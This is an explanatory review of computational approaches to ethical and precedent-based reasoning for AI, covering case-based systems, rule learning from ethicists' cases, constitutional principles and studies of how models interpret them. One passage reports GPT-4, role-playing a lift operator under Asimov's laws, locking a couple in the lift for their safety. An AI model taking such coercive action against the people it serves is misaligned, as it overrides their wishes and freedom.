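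A principle such as protecting public safety is too vague to apply by deduction. But experts who explain a decision usually connect the principle to particular facts, and McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, treats those connections as a definition of the principle. The program SIROCCO uses them to find principles and past cases that may be relevant to a new dilemma. In McLaren's tests, it did better than both a version without the connections and a program that searched the full text of the cases.

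This is a good test of whether the connections help with research, but it does not show that SIROCCO could resolve a conflict between the principles it finds, which McLaren did not build it to do. His *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* names two obstacles to automating ethics: abstract principles do not suit formal deduction, and philosophers have never agreed on the best ethical theory. The second can't make automation impossible by itself, because the engineers' board decides cases without an agreed theory. A more practical problem is that connecting a principle to some facts shows that the principle mattered there, but not necessarily what it outweighed.

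ProEthica, a later system for the same kind of case, adds language models. According to *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, it finds precedents by textual similarity and shared concepts, then guides and checks the model's analysis with structured constraints. It too is meant to assist professionals and leave the judgement to them. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026) observes that practitioners already treat their profession's decided cases as precedent. This makes these methods unusually easy to use in engineering ethics.

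### Learning from cases that experts agree on

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built systems that decide value conflicts. One of them, MedEthEx, handles cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option is scored on how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. The program takes some cases labelled with the right answer and uses inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that fits all of them.

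The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and four examples were enough to produce a rule covering the rest. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great benefit. Losing only a small benefit does not justify a challenge, so the rule does more than rank one duty above another. Bench-Capon and colleagues represent this kind of trade-off with degrees of promotion.

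The Andersons' GenEth extends the approach to other fields and collects its cases through a dialogue with ethicists. In a test with 140 questions, ethicists agreed with the system's answer to 123, or 88 per cent. This result is little evidence of how GenEth would handle disputed questions, because the system learns from cases where ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the right action.

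*GenEth* argues that such agreement is likely in many areas where autonomous machines will work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. This is plausible for a robot that reminds patients to take their pills. The argument is much less helpful for a firm that wants to read its employees' messages, because that dispute is about how people should treat one another. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, ask AI researchers to respect the expertise of ethicists. An ethicist will probably know more of the arguments about privacy and security than the firm or its staff, but that knowledge alone does not entitle the ethicist to rank the two values for them.

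### Written principles and the discretion they leave

Companies that build language models have relied heavily on written principles. In Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022, a model drafts answers, criticises them using principles drawn at random from a list, and revises them. A model then judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgements help to train the final system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that models resemble judges because both must apply general language to situations that nobody foresaw.

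*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an extreme interpretation. GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The prompt described a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

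He and colleagues then adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

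These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about values. Many conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with equality, so the models may have differed over whether an answer that never mentions it breaks the rule. A second experiment fits this explanation. One model judged compliance under 12 methods of interpretation adapted from law, and another reworded the rules to reduce the differences between those judgments. For example, a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture was changed to say that they must not "promote or condone" it. On a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. An answer about cooking clearly satisfies the new rule, but it is debatable whether it satisfies the old one.

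The new rule is also less strict, because an answer that stays neutral about torture complies with it. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. They also tested one rule at a time, so they did not measure what happens when rules conflict.

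In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between principles in two public datasets used to train models. Each item is a pair of answers, one of which a human annotator preferred. They used GPT-4o to determine which answer better followed each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, leaving the annotator to decide which should prevail.

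Even when the principles favoured the same answer, annotators chose the other one 29 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats these departures as a sign that the principles people enforce can differ from the ones they write down. But some of them may only reflect differences in interpretation, because an annotator whose reading of a principle differed from GPT-4o's would also be counted as defying that principle.

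Buyl and colleagues used the conflicts to infer priorities, much as Bench-Capon and Sartor inferred value preferences from decisions. They gave each principle c a weight w(c), chosen so that when c conflicts with another principle d, c prevails with a probability close to

1 / (1 + e^−(w(c) − w(d))).

When two principles conflict, each has an even chance of prevailing if their weights are equal. If one weighs 1 more than the other, it has a 73 per cent chance. In the dataset that Anthropic collected to make models harmless, annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, each ranked more than a third of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators.

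This method credits a win to every principle on the winning side. For *Keeble*, it would record that productivity and property each outweighed the goal of less litigation, although both may have been needed, as the defendant in *Young* argued. With thousands of decisions, many such errors may even out, but they will persist for principles that nearly always appear together.

### Building precedents for AI conduct

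Examples can reduce this discretion. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models illustrate rules with invented conversations and mark which answers are acceptable. These conversations work like the hypotheticals that judges put to lawyers, except that the company both asks the question and gives the ruling. *From compliance to comprehension*, a commentary by Britain's professional body for computing (BCS) on Anthropic's newer constitution, objects that companies typically write and police such documents themselves and can change them without notice.

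Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose that experts and the public supply the cases. The researchers tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed when an AI system should answer in detail, answer in general terms, ask for more information or refuse. One question came from the owner of an online game that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played the game and whether its advertisers collected data too.

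GPT-4 then wrote variations on the question in which the advertisers collect no data, collect their own data, or collect it and share it with the game's owner. These variations resemble points along a HYPO dimension, with a language model changing the facts. Under the proposal, experts would choose the dimensions, and members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of answer is.

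Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether precedents guide decisions better than written rules do. The 95 participants either decided whether to remove comments from a Reddit community or rated how toxic posts would seem to a particular group. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked which were genuine precedents, and the system derived the decision from those. Language models did the same tasks. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, precedents led to the group's actual decision than guidelines did.

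| Group whose decisions were the standard | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

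The participants who used precedents also made a free decision, which did not have to follow the cases they had marked. In the first four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines, so just seeing the precedents was apparently not enough to improve accuracy. In AmItheAsshole, however, where people judge one another's behaviour in personal disputes, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made from guidelines.

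The precedents in this experiment were less binding than a court's. Participants could discard any precedent with a click, without explaining how it differed from the case at hand. The system retrieved cases by similarity of text, which may not reflect the features that matter. A decision counted as "accurate" if it matched what the group had already decided, so a community that treated some members unfairly would get a system that continued to do so. Precedents captured these groups' unwritten standards well, but the experiment did not test what to do when two groups' standards conflict.

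### What courts have that a machine judge may lack

Suppose the firm and its employees debate the reading of messages online, and the judge is a program with a case base of earlier verdicts on workplace privacy.

A court's precedents bind because the court has authority over the parties and over lower courts. The program has no such authority, so its earlier verdicts bind nobody. Its operator can still require new verdicts to be consistent with earlier ones, and can test for this with Horty's reason model. Consistency lets debaters prepare, but it is no evidence that the earlier verdicts were right. Someone both sides accept has to choose the precedents. The engineers' review board and a forum's moderators can do this within their own groups. On a debating site, the two sides could agree on a set of precedents before they start.

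Courts can also correct their mistakes through appeals and by overruling old decisions. Canavotto's rule against adding new conflicts to a case base does not remove a bad precedent. Removal matters more with machines. Buyl and colleagues note that legal precedents develop gradually, which leaves time for review, whereas a deployed model can repeat one choice across millions of conversations. A program could list the later verdicts that could have gone either way without a given precedent, but people would have to decide whether to withdraw the precedent and what to do about the debaters who had lost because of it.

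The parties may disagree about the facts as well. The firm says it warned its staff that it might read their messages, and the staff deny it. A court can hear witnesses and has rules about who must prove what. The program probably can't question anyone, but it can decide the case under both versions. If the staff win either way, it can leave the disagreement unresolved. If the result depends on whether the firm gave the warning, the organisers need a rule about the burden of proof, or the program must give a verdict for each version.

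Missing reasons are easier to fix. Applying the reason model requires knowing why the winning side won. A judge's opinion usually gives at least some indication of this, but a vote, a moderator's decision to remove a comment or an annotator's choice between two answers does not. Without a reason, a precedent settles only a fortiori cases. People who build case bases could make each precedent apply to more cases by asking decision-makers to mark the decisive factors.

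A shared order of values is the hardest thing to replace. Chen and Zhang gave each group its own precedents, which works when a community moderates itself. But the online debate's audience may include some people who put security first and others who put privacy first. The program can work out who wins under each order, as Bench-Capon's model does for different audiences. If the employees win under both, it can name them the winners. If the winner depends on the order, it can report that, but anyone who wants a single winner has to choose an order and defend it to the people who reject it.

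People may also agree on a case while disagreeing about principles, an idea that Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and applies to AI. People who rank privacy and security differently might all let the firm read one employee's messages after strong evidence of theft, and all forbid it to search everyone's messages for signs of pregnancy. A case base limited to cases like these would not require people to agree on how to rank values. But it would settle only disputes at least as clear as the cases it contained, and the firm and its employees are more likely to argue about cases that fall between these two.

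For those cases, the builders could ask the public, as Feng and colleagues propose, but they should not rely on average ratings. If half the audience rates a verdict 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Keeping each group's ratings separate would at least let the program treat them as two sets of precedents.
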